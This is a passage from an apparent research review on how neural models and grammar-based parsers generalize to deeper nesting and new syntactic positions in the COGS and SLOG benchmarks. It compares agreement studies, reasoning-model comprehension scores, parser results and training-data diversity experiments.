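A model represents each number by a vector that it adjusts during training. *ReCOGS* explains that if 47 is the highest number in the training data, the vector for 48 keeps its random starting value. A model trained from scratch then has to write a symbol it has never used, and even a perfect grasp of the grammar would not let it work out which symbol that is. Many Transformers also learn a vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for positions beyond those seen in training are also untrained.

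Joining existing COGS training examples end to end and renumbering their variables added long formulas and high variable numbers to the training data, but no deeper nesting. Before this change, a small Transformer scored 0.4 percent on deeper complement clauses and 8.4 percent on deeper prepositional phrases. With up to 3,072 joined examples, both the Transformer and an LSTM far exceeded the best earlier results for sequence models, which were 25 and 35 percent. The models had therefore failed on deeply nested COGS sentences mostly because of length.

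Untrained vectors can't be the whole explanation, though, because BART and T5 still scored zero on the deeper complement clauses in COGS, even though their pretraining had included numbers like 48 many times. The joined examples also trained the models to produce long outputs, and the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from that.

SLOG has the same problem with numbers, since its longest training sentence has 28 tokens and its longest test sentence has 61. Scoring that ignores the numbering does not help a model that cannot produce enough distinct numbers. This limit may explain some of the zero scores on long formulas, but it cannot explain the failures at depth 3, where every number appeared in training. COGS contains no center embedding, so the success with joined examples applies only to tail recursion.

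### Nested agreement in models trained on ordinary text

Researchers can use subject-verb agreement to test nesting without logical forms. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the inner verb "holds" must agree with "man", and the outer verb "are" with "keys". A language model passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) used this test on an LSTM trained on the Italian Wikipedia. They first switched off units to find which ones carry a subject's grammatical number to a distant verb. In 20 such networks, removing an average of two units out of 1,300 reduced accuracy on plural subjects to chance when a singular noun stood before the verb. Other units also stored number, but each new noun overwrote it.

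While the few long-range units hold the number of the outer subject, they cannot also hold that of the inner one. The network should therefore fail on the inner verb if another noun separates it from its subject, even though the outer verb is further from its own subject. As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the network chose the wrong form of the inner verb more often than the right one.

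The researchers then gave the same kinds of sentences to 61 Italian-speaking students, who read them word by word and reported errors. The students also missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. On the hardest sentences, however, they stayed marginally above chance (p = 0.028).

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test in English with four sizes of GPT-2. The largest model was almost perfect when the inner subject and verb were adjacent, as in "The keys that the man holds are red". With three more words between them, all four models fell below chance on the inner verb in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", for example, the models preferred "hold" to "holds".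 Distance alone does not explain these errors, because the models remained above chance on the outer verb, which is farther from its subject.

This result does not fully support the paper's title. The models were below chance in only one of the eight combinations of singular and plural, and they generally made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones. They did not fall below chance in the reverse condition, with a plural inner subject between two singular nouns. If the models were generally unable to keep track of two subjects, both conditions should have been affected. A preference for plural verbs, strengthened by two plural nouns, would explain why they fell below chance in only one.

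*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarizes a different objection, raised by Andrew Lampinen in 2023, that the comparison had treated people and models differently. The Italian students received instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every sentence. The models received only an unfinished sentence, with no indication of the task. Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a large Transformer from DeepMind, several example sentences before each test sentence, and it then did better than the students, even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalyzed the students' answers and found that, even after practice, the students performed near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures.

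I think this reply refutes the claim that Transformers cannot process such sentences. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so Chinchilla must already have had whatever it used to solve the task. But a prompt that contains the tested structure also shows the model what to look for. The few-shot results therefore don't show that a model tracks nested subjects when it reads or writes ordinary text.

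Reading times can be used to compare models with people whose task is mainly to read. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares published reading times with surprisal from eleven Transformers of up to four billion parameters. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word, and higher surprisal should go with slower reading. People read the incorrect verb "were" faster in "The slogan on the posters were designed" than in "The slogan on the poster were designed", because the plural noun "posters" makes "were" seem acceptable. This effect occurs only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong.

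All eleven models reproduced the effect when the misleading noun was in a prepositional phrase. The second experiment used object-gap relative clauses, in which the misleading noun was the subject of the main clause and the verb belonged to the relative clause, as with "keys", "man" and "holds". On these sentences, the models' predictions differed widely from one another, and none matched the human pattern. So models differ from human readers even with a single level of nesting, at least when the models have had no instruction or examples.

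### Comprehension at up to six levels

An agreement test shows whether a model picks the right form of a verb, but not whether it can identify who did what. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests comprehension with 9,720 questions about 360 center-embedded sentences. Each sentence has one to six nested relative clauses. Half the sentences describe plausible events, as in "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced". In the other half, the verbs suit the wrong nouns, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". A model that relies on what horses and elephants usually do will answer questions about the second kind incorrectly.

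Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a version of each that writes out its reasoning before answering. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80 percent with one relative clause to between 24 and 52 percent with six. From three levels of nesting on, the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and the average gap grew to more than nine percentage points at six levels.

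These averages combine very different questions. Some are causal questions such as "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?", where the expected answer can be "none". Claude got only about half of the causal questions right even with a single relative clause, where the structure is hardly difficult, so they are a poor measure of the effect of nesting. The simplest questions, such as "What did the dog do?" and "Who startled the dog?", test the structure much more directly. These are Claude's scores on them, in percent:

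| Relative clauses | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Without reasoning, Claude evidently relied on plausibility to interpret the more deeply nested sentences. With reasoning, it answered more than 90 percent of the simple questions about who did what correctly, even with six relative clauses and misleading verbs, which suggests that reasoning removes most of the difficulty with structure. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that reasoning cannot fully overcome the models' structural limitations, but they base this on the causal questions, where Claude reached only about 60 percent accuracy at six levels.

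Reasoning also introduced errors. On implausible sentences with two relative clauses, it lowered Claude's score on medium-difficulty questions from 76.1 to 66.1 percent. One such question is how many entities the sentence mentions, and Claude and DeepSeek sometimes reached the right number, then abandoned it after further reasoning. Gemini sometimes failed to give the correct answer when that answer was strange.

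All of these models were out by mid-2025, and the frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable. The scores are therefore better evidence about what reasoning contributes than about how many levels of nesting a current model can handle.

An experiment outside language suggests why reasoning helps. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports how well open-weight models evaluate nested function calls, where the result of one function is the input to the next. When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy was at least 88 percent for a single function but at most 15 percent for eight nested ones. Working out one level at a time raised eight of the models to between 43 and 99 percent on the eight-level problems. One of them, Mistral-Small-24B, still solved 70 percent of problems with 24 levels. The three weakest models gained almost nothing from working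 step by step.

### Human limits

People have trouble with much shallower sentences than these. Fred Karlsson's 2007 corpus study is the usual source on how deeply speakers and writers nest clauses. Citing Karlsson's work, Li and colleagues put the usual limit for center embedding at two levels, and Lakretz and colleagues describe multiple center embedding as rare in writing and practically absent from speech. Training text therefore contains very few deep examples, so the deepest SLOG sentences are close to a held-out test even for pretrained models.

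Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people in a pilot study. On plausible sentences, accuracy was 83 percent at one level of nesting, 67 at two, 39 at three and 72 at four. The rise at four levels is probably due to chance, because each figure comes from three people each answering six questions about one sentence. The study is too small to show whether people or models handle a given depth of nesting better.

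Li and colleagues cite two studies that used artificial languages to control what people learned, Fitch and Hauser (2004) and McCoy, Culbertson and others (2021), as evidence that people can extend center embedding to greater depths than they were taught. But these people already spoke a language with center embedding, while a model trained from scratch on SLOG has been trained on no other data. Comparing people with pretrained models would be fairer.

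### Competence and performance

Linguists usually explain the human limit by distinguishing competence, the knowledge of a language, from performance, its use under constraints such as limited memory. On this view, "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical but too demanding to process. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) supports this account with two observations that a grammar forbidding deep nesting would not explain. Sentences become worse gradually with each level of nesting instead of suddenly at some limit, and factors such as a pronoun in the innermost clause affect how bad they seem.

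The distinction could also excuse language models' errors. Li and colleagues do not accept this, because SLOG is meant to test competence, not to simulate human limitations. But a test can measure competence only through performance, and a model, like a person, may have learned a rule that it lacks the resources to apply. Excusing its errors this way requires independent evidence that it has learned the rule. One sign would be that the errors disappear when the model gets more resources but no new grammatical information.

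Some failures on deeper nesting need not mean that a model lacks the grammar. Claude's score on simple questions about the hardest sentences rose from 43.0 to 91.9 percent when it reasoned in writing, which gave it more computation but taught it no new grammar. A Transformer processes each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many nested steps it can complete before answering. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that self-attention can in principle handle nesting up to a bounded depth, but treats whether a trained model generalizes beyond the depths in its training data as a separate question. The earlier failures of the COGS models that improved with joined examples also need not reflect missing grammar, because those examples contained no deeper nesting.

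Limited memory does not explain why the Transformer trained from scratch on SLOG scored zero on center embedding at depth 3. The model got over 99 percent of new sentences with familiar patterns right, and these should include center embedding at depth 4. If it has enough memory for four levels, it also has enough for three, so the failure must come from what it learned.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* raises another problem for the comparison. People can recognize that a sentence is grammatical but unlikely, as with deep center embedding, or ungrammatical but likely, as with "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A language model gives every sentence a single probability, which does not separate grammaticality from likelihood. Wang, in *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2 and Gemma 2 assigned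 different surprisal to grammatical and ungrammatical center-embedded sentences but did not reproduce native speakers' categorical judgments. This shows a limit of probability as a measure of grammatical knowledge, though a model might still distinguish grammaticality from likelihood internally.

Evidence from inside a network can be more decisive. Lakretz and colleagues expect a fully recursive mechanism to work in much the same way at each level of nesting until it runs out of resources. Their LSTM instead uses long-range units for the outer clause and less reliable short-range units for the inner one, which is enough for most sentences in ordinary text. Giving this network more memory would not reveal a hidden recursive rule, because it handles the two clauses with different mechanisms.

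## Parsers with a built-in grammar on the same tests

AM-Parser, a parser with a built-in grammar, scores at least 99.5 percent on each of the six SLOG tests of nesting depth. It also scored 78 percent on COGS sentences with a prepositional phrase on the subject, where BART and T5 scored zero. Because AM-Parser doesn't have to learn from examples how phrases combine, it is a useful comparison for relative clauses on subjects. If the other models fail only because they lack the general rule for modified nouns, a parser that has the rule should succeed.

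### Labels and rules

In AM-Parser and two parsers that Zichao Wei built in 2026, a neural network gives each word a label that specifies what the word can combine with, and rules then combine the labeled words into larger and larger phrases. On SLOG, all three parsers start from the word vectors of an encoder pretrained on ordinary text, usually BERT.

*AMR Dependency Parsing with a Typed Semantic Algebra* (Groschwitz, Lindemann and colleagues, 2018) presents AM-Parser, which produces meanings as graphs. The network labels each word with a small graph, which may have open slots. The graph for "slept", for example, has a slot for the sleeper. The network also predicts which words depend on which, and two operations then join the graphs. "Apply" fills a slot, as when "cat" fills the slot in "slept". "Modify" attaches an optional addition, such as "soundly" to "slept" or "that froze" to "cat".

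The modify operation leaves the type of the modified word unchanged, so the modified word can combine with whatever the plain word can. For nouns, this amounts to the general rule NP → NP RC, which the other models have to infer from the data. AM-Parser only has to find the right labels and dependencies, without learning that "the cat that froze" can be a subject.

The same operations apply at every level of nesting, but the network can still attach a phrase to the wrong word. In Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022), *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, AM-Parser scored 100 percent on the more deeply nested complement clauses of COGS but only 36 percent on the more deeply nested prepositional phrases. A verb like "said" takes only one clause, but a noun can take any number of modifiers, so the network has to choose a noun for each phrase. COGS always attaches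 a prepositional phrase to the noun just before it. When the network also received the distance between words, its score on nested prepositional phrases rose to 97 percent.

### A subject-modifying relative clause, step by step

Wei's parsers use a simplified form of combinatory categorial grammar, in which a word's label also specifies the side on which it combines. An intransitive verb has the label S\NP because it combines with a noun phrase (NP) on its left to form a sentence (S). A transitive verb has the label (S\NP)/NP, so it first takes an object on its right and then a subject on its left. A complete modifier has the label NP\NP because it combines with a noun phrase on its left to form a larger noun phrase.

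For "The dog that Max saw ran", the second of these parsers drops "the" and combines the remaining words in four steps:

```
dog    that       Max    saw       ran
NP     RC_THAT    NP     TV_GAP    S\NP

1. Max + saw                   NP + TV_GAP     → S_GAP
2. that + [Max saw]            RC_THAT + S_GAP → NP\NP
3. dog + [that Max saw]        NP + NP\NP      → NP
4. [dog that Max saw] + ran    NP + S\NP       → S
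```

RC_THAT labels the relative pronoun, TV_GAP a transitive verb without its object, and S_GAP a clause with a gap. Step 1 makes Max the one who sees, because "Max" is to the left of "saw". Step 3 attaches the relative clause to "dog" and produces an ordinary noun phrase, so step 4 is the same as for "The dog ran" and makes the dog the one who runs. A fixed procedure also fills the gap after "saw" with the dog.

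Max cannot become the runner in this derivation, because the rules combine only neighboring phrases and "Max" has already joined "saw". Wei wrote 26 labels and 37 rules of this kind by hand. Given the correct labels, the rules produce the right relations for all but 13 of SLOG's 17,000 test sentences, so nearly all the parser's errors come from incorrect labels.

### Results on SLOG

Wei's first parser, in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (April 2026), uses similar labels but learns how to combine them. The second, from July 2026, uses the fixed rules above, and Wei tested it with both BERT and a stronger encoder called DeBERTa. The table compares them with AM-Parser, which Li and colleagues tested. All scores are average percentages:

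| Test | AM-Parser (BERT) | Learned rules (BERT) | Directed grammar (BERT) | Directed grammar (DeBERTa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth 3, prepositional phrases | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| Depth 5–12, prepositional phrases | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 97.8 |
| Depth 3, complement clauses | 100.0 | 100.0 | 18.8 | 81.9 |
| Depth 5–12, complement clauses | 100.0 | 100.0 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| Depth 3, center embedding | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
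| Depth 5–12, center embedding | 99.5 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 99.3 |
| Prepositional phrase on indirect object | 90.4 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 57.6 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Relative clause on indirect object | 74.4 | 100.0 | 78.4 | 95.7 |
| **Relative clause on subject** | **55.8** | **4.7** | **61.9** | **52.0** |
| Relative clause, indirect-object gap | 0.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
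| Active subject question | 99.8 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 91.9 |
| Passive subject question | 100.0 | 99.4 | 85.9 | 99.2 |
| Direct-object question, ditransitive verb | 29.4 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Indirect-object question | 41.4 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 99.7 |
| Question with a modified noun | 55.6 | 41.4 | 73.9 | 84.5 |
| Question across a clause boundary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 84.7 |
| Overall | 70.8 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

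Small differences between the columns mean little because the metrics differ somewhat. Li and colleagues compare complete formulas after reformatting them. For the learned-rule parser, a sentence counts as correct if all its labels are correct. For the directed grammar, the score covers only who did what to whom. The directed parser also drops articles, so its score cannot measure whether it distinguishes "the dog" from "a dog", a difference that SLOG's formulas record.

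No parser scores above 61.9 percent on relative clauses that modify subjects. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa raised the directed grammar's overall score by 14.8 points but lowered its score on these clauses by 9.9 points, making it the grammar's lowest score on any test.

Neither the subject position nor the relative clause causes this difficulty on its own. With DeBERTa, the parser scores 94.5 percent on subjects with prepositional phrases and 95.7 percent on indirect objects with relative clauses. Both kinds of modifier end up with the label NP\NP, and the rules treat them identically from then on, so the errors must arise earlier, when the network labels the words. The verbs are a likely source, since the main verb comes before any relative clause in the training sentences, but after it when the clause modifies the subject. Wei doesn't report which labels were wrong, so this is a guess.

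### Where AM-Parser fails

AM-Parser has trouble with the same relative clauses as LLaMA. It correctly interprets 99.3 percent of sentences like "Emma gave a fish to a cat that slept", but only 28.9 percent of those like "Emma gave a cat that slept a fish". On relative clauses that modify the subject, it scores 51.7 percent in Li and colleagues' breakdown by construction and 55.8 percent in their main results. In both low-scoring constructions, the main clause continues after the relative clause. LLaMA also did worse when the relative clause modified the indirect object than when it modified the subject.

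The built-in grammar allows the correct reading of these sentences but doesn't force the network to choose it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives the COGS example "The baby on a tray in the house screamed". AM-Parser took the nearest noun phrase, "the house", as the one who screamed and attached "the baby on a tray" somewhere arbitrary. Bruns found the same preference for the nearest noun in small Transformers without a built-in grammar.

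AM-Parser scored zero on questions across a clause boundary because Li and colleagues used a version that builds only trees without crossing links. In "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", "what" depends on "saw", and the link between them has to pass over the main verb, "say", so this version could not represent the correct analysis. Another version that allows crossing links scored 36 percent on these questions but did worse on most other tests.

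Li and colleagues attribute AM-Parser's score of zero on relative clauses with an indirect-object gap to rare labels. The parser can put a new word into a graph from the training data but cannot create a graph with a new arrangement of slots. For "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", it needs a graph for "gave" in which the modified noun is the recipient. Labels for such graphs are rare in the training data, and the network tends to predict common ones.

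AM-Parser showed the same preference on questions about objects. It interpreted "What did Emma sell to Liam?" as "What sold Emma to Liam?" The correct label for "sell" was in the training data but was much less frequent than the wrong one. The parser's accuracy on questions about direct and indirect objects ranged from 0 to 80 percent depending on the run.

Both of Wei's papers treat the two scores of zero as limits of AM-Parser's design, and the April paper states that apply and modify cannot express an indirect-object gap. Li and colleagues' analysis doesn't support this. The gap needs only a label that the network rarely predicts, and a different way of building the tree already solves a third of the long-distance questions.

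### A parser that learns its rules

The April parser replaces the fixed rules with a neural cellular automaton, a row of cells with one cell per word. All cells share one learned rule, which repeatedly updates each cell's state based on its current state and those of its two neighbors. Before the first update, the parser reduces each word's BERT vector to one of 32 codes to remove most of its information about the rest of the sentence. Information from distant words then has to travel from cell to cell.

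Wei wrote this parser's labels by hand, and a fixed grammar supplied the training targets and turned the final labels into formulas, so the claim that the parser has no handwritten rules needs qualification. Within those limits, the parser did learn to combine phrases. It averaged 100 percent on nine of the 17 types (all six depth tests and three tests with modifiers or gaps in new positions) and over 99 percent on active and passive subject questions.

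*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* traces all 5,539 of the parser's errors to two causes. In 3,586 sentences, a question removes an object from its verb, as in "What did a mouse award to a girl?", so the verb needs a label with one fewer argument. In the other 1,953, a modified noun phrase comes before the verb, which according to the paper never happens in training. Within each subtype that the paper distinguishes, the parser got either every sentence right or every sentence wrong. For example, it scored 41.4 percent on questions with modified nouns because it got all 414 questions about subjects right and all 586 questions about objects wrong.

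The first explanation depends on the paper's mistaken claim that SLOG's training data has no wh-questions. The data includes questions like "What did Emma see?", in which no object follows "see". The failures must have a narrower cause, such as a ditransitive verb or a second clause in the question.

The second explanation is also too broad. In the center-embedded phrase "the dress that the store that the girl knew sold", the modified noun "store" comes before its verb, "sold". The training data contains such phrases, and the parser scored 100 percent on them even at new depths. It could evidently combine a modified noun with a following verb inside a relative clause, but usually not in a main clause.

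The parser also correctly parsed 47 sentences in which a relative clause modifies a subject. The paper describes these relative clauses as being inside a complement clause, but in its example, "The girl that the duck broke hoped …", the relative clause modifies the main subject. If all 47 sentences have the same form as this example, as the paper states, the parser can sometimes handle a modified main subject, perhaps because "hoped" has a different label from other verbs.

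### Whether direction explains the improvement

Wei argues that the July parser does better than AM-Parser because its labels specify direction. Groschwitz and colleagues left direction out of AM-Parser's operations because the operations combine graphs, which have no word order. If direction is what helps, Wei reasons, it should raise scores on the tests that move modifiers or gaps to new positions but not on the depth tests. With BERT, the July parser leads on all five position tests, by an average of 29.9 points, and trails on all six depth tests, by an average of 31.9.

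The separate leads make a weaker case than the average:

| Position test | Lead over AM-Parser, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrase on indirect object | 7.2 |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 35.2 |
| Relative clause on indirect object | 4.0 |
| Relative clause on subject | 6.1 |
| Relative clause, indirect-object gap | 96.9 |

About two thirds of the average lead comes from the last test, where AM-Parser scores zero because of rare labels. Wei's grammar has a special label for "that" when it introduces a relative clause with a recipient gap, so its advantage on this test may not come from direction. Without this test, the average lead is 13.1 points, and most of it comes from prepositional phrases on subjects. The leads on the two tests that move relative clauses are smaller than the standard deviations between runs.

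The lower scores on the depth tests are just as concentrated, with complement clauses accounting for 85 percent of the total shortfall. Individual runs scored anywhere from 0 to 99.6 percent on these clauses. With DeBERTa, the average at depth 3 rose from 18.8 to 81.9 percent, which suggests that the difficulty was in assigning the labels.

Wei's April parser is also a problem for this explanation. Its labels specify direction too, but its results are almost the reverse, with perfect scores on depth and zero on subjects with prepositional phrases. The April paper even attributes AM-Parser's success on subjects to its lack of direction. Wei's two parsers differ mainly in whether their rules are learned or fixed. The fixed rule in step 4 above accepts any noun phrase as a subject, whereas a learned rule can remain limited to unmodified ones.

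Wei also cites the distance information that Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller added to AM-Parser as evidence that the parser lacked direction. They added this information so that the network would attach nested prepositional phrases to the nearest noun. On COGS subjects with prepositional phrases, it raised the score from 59 to 72 percent with BERT but lowered it from 38 to 26 percent without BERT.

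Direction may still help with questions about objects. When AM-Parser interpreted Emma as the thing sold, it reversed two roles that word order distinguishes. The directed rules make a noun to the left of an active verb like "sell" its agent. The July parser leads by 66.9 points on direct-object questions with ditransitive verbs. Wei did not test the same grammar without direction, explaining that all its labels and rules depend on it, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from direction and how much from other differences between the parsers.

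### What the parsers learn and what they receive

Pretraining contributes much of the parsers' success on subjects. On the regular COGS training set, AM-Parser with distance information scored 72 percent on subjects with prepositional phrases with BERT and 26 percent without it. BERT's pretraining text probably contained many modified subjects, so these tests are not strictly held out. But the April parser scored zero with the same encoder, so pretraining on such text is not enough by itself.

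The highest overall score is also somewhat optimistic because Wei compared nine encoders on the test sentences. DeBERTa scored 90.7 percent, more than ten points above any other encoder. Larger encoders were not always better. The large version of ModernBERT scored 69.8 percent, and the base version scored 79.9 percent.

Wei (2026) raises a more basic objection in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*. A program with a complete handwritten grammar could solve SLOG without any training, so test scores cannot show whether a system learned its rules or was given them. AM-Parser learns which words combine, but it is given the operations that compute the meaning of the combination. Wei concludes that AM-Parser outperforms the Transformers because its learning task is easier.

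Wei also argues that a Transformer cannot learn the part that AM-Parser receives. The argument uses a small fragment of English with "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that". Deciding whether its sentences are true is as hard as evaluating logical formulas of unlimited depth. That problem is complete for NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. According to a theorem by Kraus and colleagues, Transformers can learn to generalize to longer inputs only on problems in TC⁰, a class defined by circuits of constant depth, even if they reason step by step. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, and if so, the Transformer must fail on some long sentences.

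This argument is about computing whether a sentence is true, while SLOG only tests whether a model can produce a formula that represents the sentence's meaning. A model can write "A and not B" without computing whether A or B is true. The argument also requires nesting without limit, so it cannot explain why models fail on "The cat that froze smiled", which has a single relative clause and is no more deeply nested than their training sentences.

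## Changing the training data until the transfer succeeds

Adding layers to a Transformer does not teach it to handle prepositional phrases on subjects when it has seen them only on objects. Bruns cites a 2024 study by Petty and others in which accuracy on this COGS test stayed near zero even with 32 layers. Bruns argues that Transformers can do the task, because a program restricted to their operations can do it, but that they have trouble learning it. Other researchers have therefore kept their models small and changed the training data, without including any prepositional phrases on subjects.

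### Word positions and variable numbers

COGS numbers variables by word position, so a noun with a prepositional phrase always has a fairly high number in the training data, like the cake (x3) in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test sentence "The cake on the table burned", the cake is x1. Wu, Manning and Potts argue in *ReCOGS* that this numbering, which has nothing to do with meaning, gives a model very direct evidence that only late nouns can have such modifiers. The position vectors their Transformer learns reinforce this conclusion.

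The errors of models trained on the original data fit this explanation. The models never put the term for the prepositional phrase right after the terms for nouns with "the", where it belongs. When they did write a term for a modifier, its first variable always referred to a position that modified nouns had occupied in training.

Wu and colleagues then changed the training data in several ways and trained each model 20 times. The scores are average percentages on subjects with prepositional phrases:

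| Change to the training data | Example | Transformer | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Some objects moved to the front | The box in the tent Emma was lended. | 18.6 | 8.1 |
| Fronted objects and filler words | The box in the tent Emma was um um lended. | 20.5 | 8.7 |
| Participial phrases with their own label | A leaf painting the spaceship froze. | 24.7 | 54.9 |
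| Participial phrases with the label of prepositional phrases | A leaf painting the spaceship froze. | 82.7 | 88.7 |

Fronting changes the numbering and order of terms without adding a new kind of phrase or a modified subject. The box is still the thing someone lends to Emma, but it now has the number x1, and the term for its modifier comes before the verb's terms. The rise from 0 to 18.6 percent shows that numbering and order were obstacles, but they can't have been the only ones, because the Transformer still got four out of five sentences wrong. SLOG's free-standing phrases are a similar remedy, and the Transformer trained on them still scored zero on modified subjects, but the training data includes only 200 such phrases.

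The 82.7 percent is much weaker evidence of structural generalization than it looks. Normally, the formula for "a leaf painting the spaceship" contains the term `leaf.acl.paint(x1, x4)`, where "acl" is a new label for participial phrases. In the version that Wu and colleagues call easy, the label is "nmod", the same as for "a leaf on the spaceship". COGS models treat "painting" as a single symbol with no connection to "painted", so it is practically another preposition. Since the training data includes subjects modified by "painting" phrases, the model only has to extend a familiar structure from "painting" to "on", which is lexical generalization.

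Wu and colleagues also built a revised dataset, called ReCOGS like their paper, with 135,547 training examples. It includes the fronted objects, the filler words and the joined examples that had helped with deep nesting, and it replaces the position-based variable numbers with random ones. The score ignores the numbering and the order of the terms. On subjects with prepositional phrases, the LSTM averages 13.4 percent and the Transformer 4.5 percent. Both models do considerably better across the dataset with the position-based numbers restored. Numbering by position therefore helps models track which variable belongs to which word, but it also makes modified subjects look impossible.

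### Participial phrases on subjects only

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variable numbers are mostly to blame for the failure. Moisio and colleagues accept the fronting result as evidence for this, but not the 24.7 percent from participial phrases, because these phrases also add a new kind of modifier with a new kind of meaning. The revised training data had them on both subjects and objects. If they help only by putting modified nouns early in the sentence, the ones on objects should make no difference. Moisio and colleagues therefore removed those and trained Transformers again. This table shows the percentage of correct formulas for subjects with prepositional phrases:

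| Position of the participial phrases | With their own label | With the label of prepositional phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects and objects | 32.0 | 83.8 |
| Subjects only | 0.2 | 81.8 |

When participial phrases had their own label, adding them only to subjects barely helped. Word order alone can't explain this. Both versions of the data contain subjects like "A leaf painting the spaceship", where the modified noun has a low number and the term for its modifier comes early, and neither contains a prepositional phrase at the beginning of a sentence. The versions differ in whether participial phrases also occur on objects, where word order wasn't a problem.

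The objects matter because the prepositional phrases occur there. If participial phrases occur only on subjects and prepositional phrases only on objects, the data fits a language in which subjects and objects take different modifiers. Participial phrases in both positions are evidence that subjects and objects are the same kind of phrase, and therefore that subjects can take prepositional phrases too. With the shared label, the model doesn't need this evidence, so removing participial phrases from objects lowered the score by only two points.

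The 32.0 percent figure has a standard deviation of 17.6 points across runs, so its exact size is unreliable. Surface order also had some effect in a later experiment with a different formula format, where participial phrases on subjects alone raised the score from 1.7 to 6.2 percent.

### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues propose that a model generalizes to a new structure when it has seen enough other structures of the same type. They call this variety "type diversity" and measure it by counting constructors, the grammar rules that build phrases of a given type. For noun phrases, one constructor combines a determiner with a noun, as in "a cat" and "the mice". Another adds a prepositional phrase, as in "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic". Replacing "cat" with "dog" adds no constructor, but "a man that painted a spaceship" adds one because it contains a relative clause.

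The original COGS training data has only three kinds of noun phrase (names, plain nouns, and nouns with a prepositional phrase), and the last never occurs as a subject. This gives a model little evidence that noun phrases form a single category. By contrast, COGS has about 400 nouns, and even its smallest word class, verbs like "say" that take a clause, has about 20 members. This could explain why the lexical tests are much easier.

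To test the idea, Moisio and colleagues added more kinds of noun phrase to COGS, one after another, while keeping prepositional phrases on objects only. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it. The scores are averages over 12 runs on subjects with prepositional phrases:

| Training data | Percent correct | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain nouns, names, and prepositional phrases on objects | 1.7 | 1.7 |
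| + participial phrases on subjects | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| + participial phrases on objects | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| + adjectives | 26.0 | 13.7 |
| + relative clauses | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| + plural nouns | 69.3 | 12.7 |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| + two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 | 1.9 |

The full training set has about 60 percent more tokens than the original, so size alone could have caused the improvement. To rule this out, Moisio and colleagues enlarged the original set by the same amount with new sentences made by swapping words in old ones, so that "Mary saw a cat on a mat" became "Emma painted a cup on a table". The score was 2.1 percent before the change and 1.7 percent after.

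Adding seven more verb tenses also tests whether variety of any kind helps, because it introduces no new kind of noun phrase. The score rose by only four points, less than half the standard deviation.

Adding relative clauses brought the largest gain, 29 points. But Moisio and colleagues tested only one order of additions, so we can't tell from the table how much each kind of phrase would contribute alone. Adjectives might have helped more if they had been added after relative clauses.

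The final step to 92.4 percent relies on phrases that closely resemble the ones in the test. In "the dog a2 a deck", the invented word "a2" stands between two nouns where "on" would, and the phrase's term in the formula differs from a prepositional phrase's only in its label. Moisio and colleagues still count this as structural generalization, since the label is different and the model never sees "on" in a subject. Resemblance alone doesn't explain the high score, though, because the participial phrases with their own label resemble prepositional phrases in the same way and helped much less.

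Moisio and colleagues suspect that in ordinary English the gap between lexical and structural generalization is insignificant. Their richest training set has five natural kinds of noun phrase, whereas English has many more, including possessives ("the cat's owner") and compounds ("a fire engine"). They are extrapolating from small artificial datasets, and they don't claim that enough diversity would bring a Transformer to human-level accuracy.

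### Diversity in SCAN

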